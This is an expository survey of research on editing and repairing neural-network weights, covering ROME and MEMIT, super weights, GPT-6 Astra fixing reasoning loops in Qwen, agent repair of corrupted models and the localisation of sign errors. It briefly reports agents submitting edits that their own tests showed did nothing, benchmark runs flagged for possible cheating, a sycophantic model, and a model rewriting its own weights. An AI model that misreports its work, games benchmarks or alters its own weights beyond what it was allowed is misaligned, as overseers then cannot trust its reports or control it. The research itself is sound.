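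Part of the problem may have been a bug in ordinary code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the original ROME program computed its keys inconsistently, and they used a corrected version. They also tested editing on real mistakes, taking questions from three widely used collections that their models had answered wrongly. With the scoring common in earlier studies, single ROME edits corrected 95.5% of the errors of Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from Meta. Under realistic conditions, they corrected 58.5%, and six editing methods averaged 38.5%.

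The usual scoring fed the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. It also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. This hid a common failure, in which the edited model kept generating text after giving the right answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In a controlled test on Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when Yang and colleagues let the model generate text until it stopped on its own.

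The corrected program did not solve the problem of repeated editing. After 1,000 successive ROME edits, each of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. At most 2.8% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why small edits can do so much harm. They compare the change that an edit causes along each direction of the activations with the size that activations normally have along it:

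relative change = size of the change / typical size in that direction

To illustrate with invented numbers, a change of 0.01 is negligible in a direction where activations are typically around 10, but it is ten times the normal signal where they are around 0.001. Ren and colleagues found many very weak directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, the largest relative changes were concentrated in these weak directions. The researchers do not assume that these directions carry important information. The calculation therefore shows how a small edit can distort the activations, but the evidence linking this distortion to lost abilities is correlational.

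Their experiments were less ambiguous. Weight editing consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple retrieval system, which stores new facts separately and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, did better in every condition they tested. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, also question whether high scores on the usual benchmarks show that an edit has changed what the model has stored.

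This research only partly met the three tests for a cause in the weights. Tracing narrowed the search to the middle MLP layers and the last subject token, but it did not identify the weights responsible for a particular fact. The lookup-table account explains how an edit changes an answer and why similar subjects change with it, but not how a model came to store the wrong city. ROME can repair a single fact for direct questions, though it often damages related facts. For most practical purposes, it is safer to supply the right fact in the prompt, which requires no knowledge of the weights.

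## Faults that sit in a few weights, and AI systems that repair them

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. The model then produced gibberish, and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Deleting 7,000 other large weights instead lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points. If one weight can matter this much, some failures might also be caused by a few weights, which an engineer or another AI system could find and correct.

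### Weights that a whole model depends on

To find such a "super weight", Yu and colleagues run the model once and look at the inputs and outputs of the second weight matrix in each MLP block. In an early layer, one input and one output are far larger than the rest. The super weight is in the matrix column for that input and the row for that output. It produces a single huge activation, which the residual stream carries through the later layers. If the super weight is removed, the model gives much more probability to common words such as "the".

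A model can also collapse when it loses a slightly larger set of weights that are harder to spot. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, a preprint, give each weight θ a score that combines its size with the gradient, which measures how fast the loss ℓ changes as the weight changes:

score = −θ · ∂ℓ/∂θ

Multiplying the weight by 1 + ε, for a small ε, changes the loss by about −ε times the score. For example, a hypothetical weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.03 scores −0.06, and one of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 scores −0.005. Ranking by gradient alone would put the second weight first, although a 10% change in it would affect the loss far less.

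Datta and colleagues zeroed about 1,500 weights with extreme scores in Llama-3.2-3B, roughly one weight in two million. The model then got almost nothing right on most of their tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did less damage. The score identifies fragile weights well, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting them. Deleting a weight means ε = −1, so the formula predicts a change in loss equal to the score. Deleting the weights with the most negative scores should therefore improve the model, but it ruins the model too, because the formula holds only for small changes and deletion is a large one.

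This doesn't make such weights the cause of ordinary errors. Suppose Llama-7B names the wrong city for a landmark, and an engineer deletes the super weight to see whether it is responsible. The wrong answer disappears, along with nearly all the right ones. The weight has the same value when the model answers correctly, so it doesn't explain why this answer went wrong. In the checkout program, deleting the line that loads the price list would likewise spoil every total, but the overcharge for ten items comes from another line.

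Missing weights can make a model repeat itself, which is a familiar fault. After losing 8,000 of its weights, the model Qwen3-4B answered a math problem about a boy named Greg by repeating his name without end. A smaller model from the same family had a similar fault with all its weights in place, and an AI system removed most of it.

### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and three co-authors published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They described eight experiments in which GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, read, repaired or wrote the weights of much smaller networks. They use "weight-space programming" to mean that a general-purpose language model reasons about a network's weights and writes new values itself, without gradient-based training. *Weight-space programming for tractor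 guidance controller* (2026) reports that in one of the experiments, Astra repaired a network of 171,664 weights that drives a car in a physics game, in a single reply and without tools.

The experiment closest to ordinary debugging used Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 800 million weights. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often got stuck repeating the same passage. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

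Astra worked in a Python session with access to Qwen's weights. It studied Qwen's answers to practice problems and chose on its own which values to change. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives its limit as 50 forward passes, which are runs of the network without training. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. According to the technology site iXBT's *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* ("Like gene editing for neural networks", 2026), Astra traced the loops to a direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights there, or 0.016% of the total.

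| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, right answers | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500, answers that reached the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (word problems), right answers | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, give a formula for one common edit of this sort. To weaken what a matrix W writes along a direction u, the editor replaces W with

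W′ = W − α · u · uᵀ · W

Here u has length one and α is the fraction to remove. For example, if u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, an output of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4). Unlike steering, the edit is permanent.

The edit to Qwen has held up in an independent check. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) rebuilt the edit from the MIT group's released files. The edited model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with one answer per problem, whereas the MIT group had averaged over four.

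The numbers in the table suggest that the fault mainly kept the model from finishing its answers. Before Astra's edit, about 7% of the answers finished and about 8% were right, so unfinished answers accounted for nearly all the lost points. After the edit, about 67% finished and 48% were right, so at least 19% finished but were wrong because of ordinary mistakes in mathematics, which the fault had hidden.

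Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely looped and made mostly ordinary mistakes. Astra failed to improve Gemma's mathematics significantly, because the errors in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault that an edit could remove. This failure is as informative as the success, since most complaints about language models concern wrong answers like these.

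### Different repairs for the same loop

The follow-up studies in the rest of this section are preprints from November 2026, released within weeks of the MIT post and before peer review. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the procedure most closely. They gave Astra the same small Qwen model and a version with 9 billion weights, and ran 16 searches across seven benchmarks.

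In each search, Astra could make up to 50 requests to run the model and up to 300 Python analyses of the weights. In some requests, the model wrote answers, which a program graded. In others, Astra fed the model a fixed text and recorded the activations and the probability of each token. Astra could edit the weights inside the transformer blocks but not the embedding or unembedding matrices. At the end, it submitted an edit or kept the original weights, and Hu and colleagues tested the result on questions Astra had not seen.

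Three of the searches started from the same small model and were meant to improve its mathematics, but each produced a different edit.

| Search | Values changed | Form of the edit | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main search | 1,023 | one column of a matrix | 29.45 |
| First repeat | 1,037,572 | rank-one update | 5.00 |
| Second repeat | 1,981,083 | a larger share of the matrix | 27.30 |

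All three edits changed the second matrix in the MLP block of layer 23, where each column holds the weights that determine what one neuron adds to the residual stream. The best edit was also by far the smallest, but another that changed nearly 2,000 times as many values did almost as well.

Three competent engineers debugging the overcharging checkout program should all trace the fault to the line with the discount rule. The searches didn't agree that closely. They did agree on the matrix, which is some evidence that layer 23 plays a part in the loops. But the MIT edit removed most of the loops by changing layers 15 and 19, without changing layer 23.

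These results could still be compatible. Layers 15 and 19 might produce a signal that keeps the model repeating itself, and layer 23 might pass it on, in which case an edit at either place would interrupt the signal. Sun and colleagues' warning about components that only collect signals from earlier layers would then apply to layer 23. An experimenter could test this by making the MIT edit and checking whether the layer-23 neuron's activation drops. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test, and they say the mechanisms behind successful edits remain unclear.

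An edit can also stop a model from overthinking without changing whatever keeps it going. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) edited only the last step of the computation in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528-8B, changing the row of the unembedding matrix that scores the end-of-reasoning marker. Yao computed the change from eight practice answers by comparing the activations in long repetitive passages with those in normal reasoning. The edit takes effect only after the model starts repeating itself, when it raises the marker's score and so ends the reasoning. On a coding test with a tight token budget, this did 14.6 percentage points better than cutting the reasoning off by force.

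As with edited facts, a successful edit doesn't show that the changed weights started the loops, or why training left the model prone to them. The edit still works quite well as a repair. The small model that Astra had edited for mathematics also gained 20.10 points on SciBench, a set of science problems, and 12.18 points on following instructions, without further changes. Such gains would be expected if looping had been lowering the model's scores on many tasks. Its score on a scientific coding benchmark stayed at zero.

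The larger Qwen model had less to repair. It solved 97.70% of the MATH-500 problems before any edit. Astra found a candidate edit that raised the model's score on the practice set by 29.69 points but lowered its MATH-500 score by 0.35. Astra rejected the edit and kept the original weights, as it did in 6 of the 16 searches. On the three benchmarks where Astra did submit an edit for the larger model, scores rose by 1.5 to 3.1 points. An editor that judged its work by the practice problems alone would have counted several edits as repairs when they were not.

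### Faults with a known cause

Damaging a network on purpose and asking an AI system to find the damage is a cleaner test than the Qwen loops, where nobody knew the right answer in advance. Fan and colleagues did this with four Qwen3.5 models, which have between 2 and 27 billion weights. In a copy of each model, they overwrote eight neighbouring rows of one layer's second MLP matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's typical entries. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt. It could run the copy 20 times and inspect its weights, but it never saw the original values of the damaged rows.

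Only the largest model succeeded. It found the corrupted matrix and wrote new values into the damaged rows. The repaired copy then solved 33.0% of a set of unseen maths problems, up from none, and recovered 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy on six image benchmarks not used in the repair. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The two middle-sized models submitted edits even though the copy still solved nothing in their own tests.

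Here the repair did locate the cause, and it worked although the new values differed from the old ones. But this fault is unusually easy to see. A row of noise 200 times too large has a norm, or overall length, about 200 times that of its neighbours, so a program that ranks the rows by norm would put the damaged ones at the top. Li and colleagues tried such a program on vision models with eight noisy rows. It zeroed the rows with outlying norms and recovered between 94% and 100% of the lost score. They point out that their models differ from Fan's, so the result doesn't prove that a program would have repaired the language model too, but it does show that Fan and colleagues should have tried one.

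Weights that cause a learned error usually have no such mark. In the skip-trigram example, the entries that produce "keep at mind" look like the rest of the table, and training put them there because they help the model predict other phrases.

Fan and colleagues also asked the undamaged 27-billion-weight model to improve itself. Eight sessions included a check of the edit on reserved problems before submission, and in five of them the model withdrew its edit. In the best session, its accuracy rose by 6.6 points, to about 64%. Here too, much of what an edit could repair was the model's failure to stop writing. In the printed example, the original model had repeated one sentence 549 times.

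Li and colleagues ran the most careful comparison between AI agents and ordinary programs. They took four vision models and introduced faults of the kind that occur when an engineer moves a model to a new system. In some cases the images arrived with their colours inverted or rotated by 90 degrees. In others, a conversion program had flipped or reordered some weights, or the software that read the output expected the coordinates in a different order. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the weights, some images and 50 runs of the network. After the first round it didn't know whether there was a fault at all. The researchers measured success by the share of the lost score that the edit restored:

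recovery = (score after edit − score with fault) / (score without fault − score with fault)

A fault counted as repaired if the recovery was at least 0.8. Over all rounds, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones alone.

After the experiments, Li and colleagues wrote a script that used what they had learned from the agent's solutions. On known kinds of fault, the script repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, nearly as many as the agent's 33. On five kinds of fault that were new to both, the agent repaired 15 of 15 models and the script only 4. An engineer who knows what kind of fault to expect can write a program to look for it, so the agent is mainly useful when nobody knows.

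Yao's program computes a few statistics for every weight matrix, such as the ratio of its largest entry to its median, and uses fixed thresholds to pick one of several standard repairs. It picked correctly in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion weights choosing from the same repairs. Yao is the work's only author and was comparing his own method with its rival. A comparison with a stronger agent would be more informative.

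In Li and colleagues' experiments, unlike those on loops, repair depended closely on diagnosis. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it had correctly identified the fault and its location, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. An AI coding assistant judged the diagnoses using written criteria. Repair probably depended on diagnosis because these faults are exact operations with exact inverses. Flipped weights can't be restored without knowing which ones were flipped, whereas a loop ends as soon as anything pushes the model towards stopping.

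Even so, the agent's repair could be in a different place from the fault. Suppose that a program supplies photographic negatives, so that each pixel value x reaches the network as x′ = 1 − x. A neuron in the first layer used to compute w · x. The agent may only change weights, so it can use the fact that

w · x = w − w · x′

The agent flips the sign of w and adds a constant, and the network works again. But the root cause was a line of code that inverted the images. If somebody later corrected that line, the edited network would fail on normal images. It would have been better to fix the code, so the agent's diagnosis was more useful than its edit.

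The agent also had weaknesses. When Li and colleagues shuffled 256 channels of a layer, it found the layer but did not reliably recover the channels' original order. If a model had two faults, one could keep the agent from noticing the other. In one type of network, it overlooked faults that lowered performance by only one to three points until the researchers gave it statistics from the healthy model for comparison. A language model that has always made a certain mistake has no healthy version to compare it with.

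### Reading weights and searching for edits

An AI system can find a good edit by understanding the weights, or by trying many edits and keeping the best. Either method may satisfy a user who only wants a working model, but only understanding the weights helps someone who wants to know the cause of a failure.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested how well an LLM can understand a network from its weights alone. He trained small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the network. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a popular collection of images in ten classes. Claude identified the dataset and noticed that the final layer separates outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In the usual order of the labels, those four are vehicles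 and the other six are animals.

Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changed only the numbering of the network's outputs. Claude found the new grouping but named the classes in the usual order, so it labelled output 2 "bird" when that output now stood for aeroplanes. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, destroying what the network had learned, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with 45% confidence instead of 90%. Claude also described a nearly perfect classifier of satellite photographs as one for animals, and named an output "frog" when it responded to a feature common in pictures of trees.

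Ahmed concludes that Claude does accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and fills in the meaning from its memory of well-known datasets. His results come mostly from single runs, and he did not test Astra, but Astra has similar limits when it works without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. In the MIT experiments, as Ahmed recounts, Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user). It could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which are activations. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 230,000 times as many weights as the larger of Liu and Yang's networks. Astra must have learned much of whatever it understood about the loops by running Qwen and analysing the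 results with code.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* also mentions another researcher, Lehmann, who observed that when repairing game-playing networks, Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits but Astra rebuilt the network's strategy. A network rebuilt this way may play well without anyone having found out what was wrong with the old one. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that models could write a game-playing strategy as ordinary code before they could write it as weights, which fits the idea that the editor often devises its own solution and then translates it into weights.

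In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) turned such tasks into a benchmark of 42 problems. They limited how often an agent could run the network and deducted points for damage to other abilities. For example, a 10% drop on an unrelated test lowered the score by 20%. The best agents did well at reading small networks and at writing networks that play games, but no agent came close to a solution fitted with gradients when repairing a language model. These results call for caution because the reference solution for half of the tasks used information or methods that the agents were not allowed, and runs that an automatic check flagged for possible cheating counted as zero until someone reviewed them. The researchers did not test Astra.

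One group of tasks in WeightBench bears directly on the difference between Qwen and Gemma. Some of the requested edits were possible because the model had the skill but something blocked it, while others were impossible because the model had never learned the skill. The agent had to tell the two kinds apart and refuse the impossible edits. Three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, scored 0.260. An engineer needs to make this distinction before searching for faulty weights, because the search is pointless if the model never learned the skill.

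Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the MIT work, suggested in the Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do these things only because it had been trained on people's earlier experiments. That would explain why it is good at removing a direction or making a rank-one change, which human researchers have done many times. According to the same article, a full understanding of the most advanced models is still a long way off.

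### Two repairs with a well-supported diagnosis

Two of the follow-up studies offer evidence for a cause beyond the success of the edit. Zhang and colleagues worked on π0.5, a network with 3.62 billion weights that controls a robot arm in a simulator. The robot could turn on the stove when the instruction used familiar words, but it picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". It had the right skill, but the unfamiliar wording led it to use the wrong one.

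Astra looked for words that sent the robot to the wrong task and changed their rows in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token. It moved each vector E part of the way towards that of a familiar word, such as "stove":

new E = (1 − α) · E + α · E(familiar word)

The best of three sessions changed 65 of the 257,152 rows. On 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen, the robot's success rate rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit repaired 48 failures and caused four new ones. The other two sessions changed 18 and 20 rows and raised the success rate to 89.4% and 88.0%. Unlike the searches on Qwen's loops, all three sessions led to the same explanation, although the sets of words picked were different.

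To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues moved the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions. The success rate fell slightly, to 85.2%, so the direction of the moves matters. They also replaced each vector with that of the familiar word Astra had chosen, which gave 90.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding the right pairs of words, and a simple dictionary could have made the substitutions. The edits did not change the result on any of the 430 instructions that contained none of the edited words.

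Astra could limit the effects of its edit more easily here than in most of a network, because the robot's program reads a row of the embedding matrix only when the corresponding token occurs in the instruction. An edit to the row for "cooker" can't change how the robot handles an instruction without that word, whereas an edit to a matrix in the middle of the network can change how it handles any instruction. The method was also of little use for other faults. In 13 further sessions on robot networks, Astra declined to submit an edit 12 times, and the one edit it submitted brought no significant gain.

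The most complete diagnosis comes from particle physics. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, studied OmniLearned, a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. Its smallest version has 3.3 million weights. According to physics, one extra particle with almost no energy should barely change the classification. But adding a single photon with a thousandth of the jet's momentum reduced the share of W-boson jets that the network recognised from 80% to 54%.

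They found that one attention head gave the added photon 57% of its attention on average, while no other head in the main part of the network gave it more than 5%. They then patched this head, replacing its output with its output for the original jet, which removed 58% of the change in the classification score. Patching two other heads removed 19% and 17%.

The researchers could also explain why the network had learned to do this. Its training data came from several simulated datasets, and part of its task was to identify which dataset a jet came from. The simulated detector recorded no photons below a certain energy in one dataset but did record them in another, so a single faint photon was a strong clue to the dataset. When the researchers added a faint photon to a jet from the first dataset, the probability that the network gave to that dataset fell from 99% to 1.5%, and the network then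 treated the jet as if it came from the second. An earlier version of the network, trained on the first dataset alone, did not have the flaw.

This account covers the training data as well as the weights, and it predicts which particles should cause trouble. Charged particles, which leave tracks that the simulations record differently, don't have the same effect. Developing the account also took a great deal of subject knowledge, such as knowing that the classification should ignore faint particles and that the simulations had different thresholds.

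Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues repaired the network in three ways. First, they used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into directions that people can interpret more easily, and edited the weights to remove three of these directions. Second, language-model agents repaired the network using at most 50 runs of it, and did better when given information about the fault. Third, the researchers fine-tuned the network on examples with added particles. Each method removed most of the sensitivity, but the first two changed far fewer weights than fine-tuning and left the rest of the network's behaviour nearly unchanged.

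The evidence about the photon thresholds came from the patching experiments, the comparison of datasets and the earlier network without the flaw. The success of three such different edits would not have revealed them. The larger versions of OmniLearned, with 60 million and 400 million weights, have the same flaw for the same reason, but more of their attention heads contribute to the response.

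## A wrong minus sign in models of 14 to 675 billion parameters

Given a determinant to compute, Qwen-2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights, answered 323. The correct value was 83. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with four rows, the textbook method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid, here called M₁ to M₄, and combines the four products with alternating signs:

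Qwen's version: −3·M₁ − (−4)·M₂ − (−4)·M₃ − (−3)·M₄ = 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

Correct version: −3·M₁ − (−4)·M₂ + (−4)·M₃ − (−3)·M₄ = 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83

Qwen calculated all the smaller determinants correctly but wrote one minus sign where there should have been a plus. Few language model mistakes are closer to the checkout program's single faulty line, because one character at a known position accounts for the whole error. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a preprint of November 2026 by Shradha Agarwal and two colleagues, looks for the part of the network that writes such signs. It has not been peer-reviewed, and it is the only source for most of what follows.

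### Collecting wrong signs

Agarwal and colleagues studied five openly available models: Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion weights), Mistral-Small (24 billion), Google's Gemma-3 (27 billion), Meta's Llama-3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen-2.5. They gave each model a separate set of determinant problems with whole-number entries from −5 to 5, and used a program to compute the exact answers. Gemma solved 88% of its problems, so the researchers needed 4,050 to collect enough mistakes. Qwen solved 20%, so 675 were enough.

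The second task was integration by parts, a technique from calculus that replaces one integral with another:

∫u dv = uv − ∫v du

Each use of the rule introduces a minus sign, and using it again puts a new minus sign inside the old one, so signs are easy to lose. Every model received 1,294 integrals.

Two language-model judges examined the wrong answers and kept a case only if the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign. People decided the ambiguous cases. This left 1,528 sign errors, and the researchers added 1,725 correct answers containing the same kinds of sign. They used 1,000 of these 3,253 cases as a discovery batch for choosing layers and designing tests, and held out the other 2,253 for the tests themselves.

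Before scoring a model's held-out cases, the researchers recorded six predictions about it in a public version-control system. Of the 30 predictions, 29 had numerical pass marks, and 23 passed, including an exploratory test added later. Fixing the predictions in advance makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. But the pass marks came from the discovery batch, so a pass mostly means that the held-out cases behaved like that batch.

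The preprint is also inconsistent about Gemma. In the main text, the researchers say they chose layers 58 and 60 using the discovery batch, but in an appendix they say they fixed layers 55 and 58 in advance and that the better pair came from the held-out data. Gemma's results may therefore be a less independent test than the others.

### Reading the sign at each layer

To study a case, the researchers fed the model its own solution up to the token before the sign and measured how strongly it favoured the sign it had written:

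lead = logit of the written sign − logit of the other sign

A lead of 1 makes the written sign about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a lead of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

The logit lens calculates this lead at earlier points in the network. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream after a given layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Direct logit attribution measures what a single block adds. For a minus sign, the calculation is

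contribution = block output · d

d = unembedding row for "−" minus unembedding row for "+"

If the lead is 1 after one layer and the next layer's blocks contribute 3, the lens shows the running total, 1 and then 4, while attribution separates the contributions and credits the second layer with 3. The model rescales the residual stream just before unembedding, and *The Hydra Effect*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, explains that the contributions add up exactly only if the scale factor is held at its value from the actual run.

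In Qwen's wrong determinant, the lens shows a lead of 4.8 for the minus before any layer has run. The last token before the sign was a pair of closing brackets, and Qwen's embedding and unembedding matrices alone make a minus more likely after that token, whatever the problem. This is the same direct path as in a one-layer transformer. Because this initial lead is the largest, an engineer who looked only for the largest lead would have blamed the brackets. But the lead turns negative through the middle of the network and becomes positive for good only in the last 5% of the layers.

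The analysis covers only cases with a final lead of at least 2, since a smaller lead gives no clear decision to locate. Among these, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 72% to 97% of the determinant errors, depending on the model, and for 70% to 100% of the integral errors. Correct signs appeared just as late, except in Gemma's determinants, where early layers copied minus signs from the text the model had just written. In four of the five models, the signs of simple subtractions appeared late in every case.

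The researchers also applied the two readouts to Mistral-Large, with 675 billion weights, which had made 51 sign errors on larger determinants. In 39 of them, the lead peaked in the last quarter. They did not run the causal tests on this model because those would have required too much computation, so the result shows when the sign becomes visible but not which layers are responsible for it.

The logit lens detects information only once it is in a form that the unembedding can read. An error computed earlier and carried forward would therefore not necessarily have shown up in the middle layers, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it would have. An earlier layer could have recorded that "this is the third term" or failed to keep the count, and a late layer could then have turned that into a minus. As with the loops in the small Qwen model, the last layers may only be acting on a signal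 from elsewhere.

### Layers that stamp and layers that amplify

In each model, a few late MLP blocks contribute much of the lead, although in Phi-4 the contributions are spread more widely. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways such a layer can act. A "stamp" pushes towards a minus regardless of which sign the model is about to write. An "amplifier" pushes towards whichever sign is already ahead. To tell them apart, they averaged each layer's contribution to the written sign separately for minuses and pluses.

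| Layer and type of determinant answer | When the model wrote a minus | When it wrote a plus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75, wrong answers | +1.74 | −0.72 |
| Qwen, layer 75, right answers | +1.72 | −1.02 |
| Llama, layer 79, wrong answers | +1.13 | +2.99 |
| Llama, layer 79, right answers | +2.76 | +3.38 |
| Gemma, layer 58, wrong answers | +2.18 | −0.98 |
| Gemma, layer 58, right answers | +4.56 | +2.30 |

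Qwen's layer 75 is a stamp. It pushes against a plus sign even when the plus is correct, and Qwen still writes those pluses because layer 77 pushes toward them. Llama's layer 79 is an amplifier. Gemma's layer 58 looks like a stamp in wrong answers and an amplifier in right ones, so these labels don't always describe a fixed property of the weights.

This partly explains Qwen's error: the model is biased toward minus signs, and sometimes nothing opposes that bias strongly enough. But the same layers write both the right and the wrong signs, so identifying those layers doesn't explain why layer 77 corrected the sign for other determinants but not for this one.

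The search also stopped well short of individual weights. Qwen has 72 billion weights in 80 layers, so narrowing the search to one layer leaves roughly 900 million candidate weights.

There is only a hypothesis about where the preference comes from. Written mathematics marks negative results ("−67") but usually leaves positive ones bare ("67"), so a model may learn to predict a minus. The researchers compared Qwen with its base version, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. On 49 short sums, the base model's layer 78 already pushed towards a minus regardless of the written sign, and fine-tuning had strengthened the push. Much of the preference therefore arose in pre-training. The researchers did not count signs in any training text or run this comparison on another model.

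### Subtracting the minus

Attribution is a calculation on an undisturbed run, so the researchers tested it by interfering. They took the direction d, rescaled it to length one and subtracted it from the outputs of two late MLP blocks at the token before the sign:

new output = output − α · (output · d) · d

With α = 1, the output loses its component along d. With α = 3, the component reverses and doubles, so a push of 4 towards the minus becomes a push of 8 towards the plus. Fan and colleagues applied the same operation by editing a weight matrix, but here it acts at one token and doesn't change the weights.

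On the held-out integrals, the strongest dose changed 13 of Llama's 14 mistaken minuses to pluses. This is the preprint's most striking result, but the sample is very small. The table combines both batches.

| Model | Minus changed in wrong determinants | Minus changed in wrong integrals | Correct minus lost in determinants | Correct plus lost in determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
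| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

Some of the successful changes introduced errors. In 9 of Llama's 42 determinant cases, the edit replaced a correct minus. On the integrals, where the edit worked best, it also removed all 24 of Llama's correct minuses. The direction encodes that the sign is a minus, but not whether that minus is wrong. Llama solves about four in five determinants without help, so applying the edit to every sign would almost certainly spoil far more answers than it corrected.

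A random direction of matched size changed 1 sign in 923. This rules out general disturbance as the explanation, but the control is weak. The direction d is the difference between the two output scores, and the edits act close to the output, so subtracting d lowers the score for "−" almost directly. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions barely changes that score. The experiment shows that these layers contribute much of the final score difference in favor of "−", but it gives little evidence that the choice of sign is determined there.

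Copying activity from right answers into wrong ones didn't work either. Replacing the output of Llama's layer 79 in wrong answers with its average from right answers changed 27 of 189 signs. But the two groups contained different mixtures of pluses and minuses, and when the averages came from answers with the same written sign, only 8 changed. Qwen's stamp layers behave so similarly in right and wrong answers that there was hardly anything to copy.

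All these tests measured only the next token, so they do not show whether Qwen would have gone on to write 83 after the plus. The researchers could not score complete solutions at scale because many ended without a readable final answer when models continued after a strong edit.

### Why Phi-4 kept its minus

Phi-4 had the clearest late peaks of the five models (97% on determinants and 100% on integrals) and was the hardest to change. One reason is that the wrong sign had such a large lead, a median of 17.8 logits on determinants in the discovery batch, or odds of about 50 million to one. The median was between 5 and 8 for most of the other models and 3 or less for Mistral-Small.

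Whether an edit reverses a wrong sign depends on how large the sign's lead is compared with what the edited layers contribute to it. On held-out integrals, Llama's wrong signs had an average lead of 14.6, and the strongest edit lowered the lead of its minuses by 20.7, enough to reverse most of them. The same edit lowered Phi-4's lead by 15.1, but that lead had averaged 22.0. Llama's result contradicts the preprint's prediction that subtraction would work well on stamps and poorly on amplifiers, since Llama is the purest amplifier.

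The other reason is that about 15 late MLP blocks contributed to Phi-4's wrong signs on determinants, and the two that the researchers edited supplied only 19% of the MLP blocks' total contribution. A single very strong edit, with α = 12, changed 12 of 57 determinant signs. Removing the two layers' contributions in amounts calculated separately for each case changed the signs in about half of a small sample.

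The researchers also replaced the outputs of all 15 layers with averages, which lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. They interpret this as redundancy, with other parts of the network making up for what was removed. A simpler explanation may be that the averages came from Phi-4's errors. It wrote a minus in 88% of them, so the replacement outputs would still push towards a minus.

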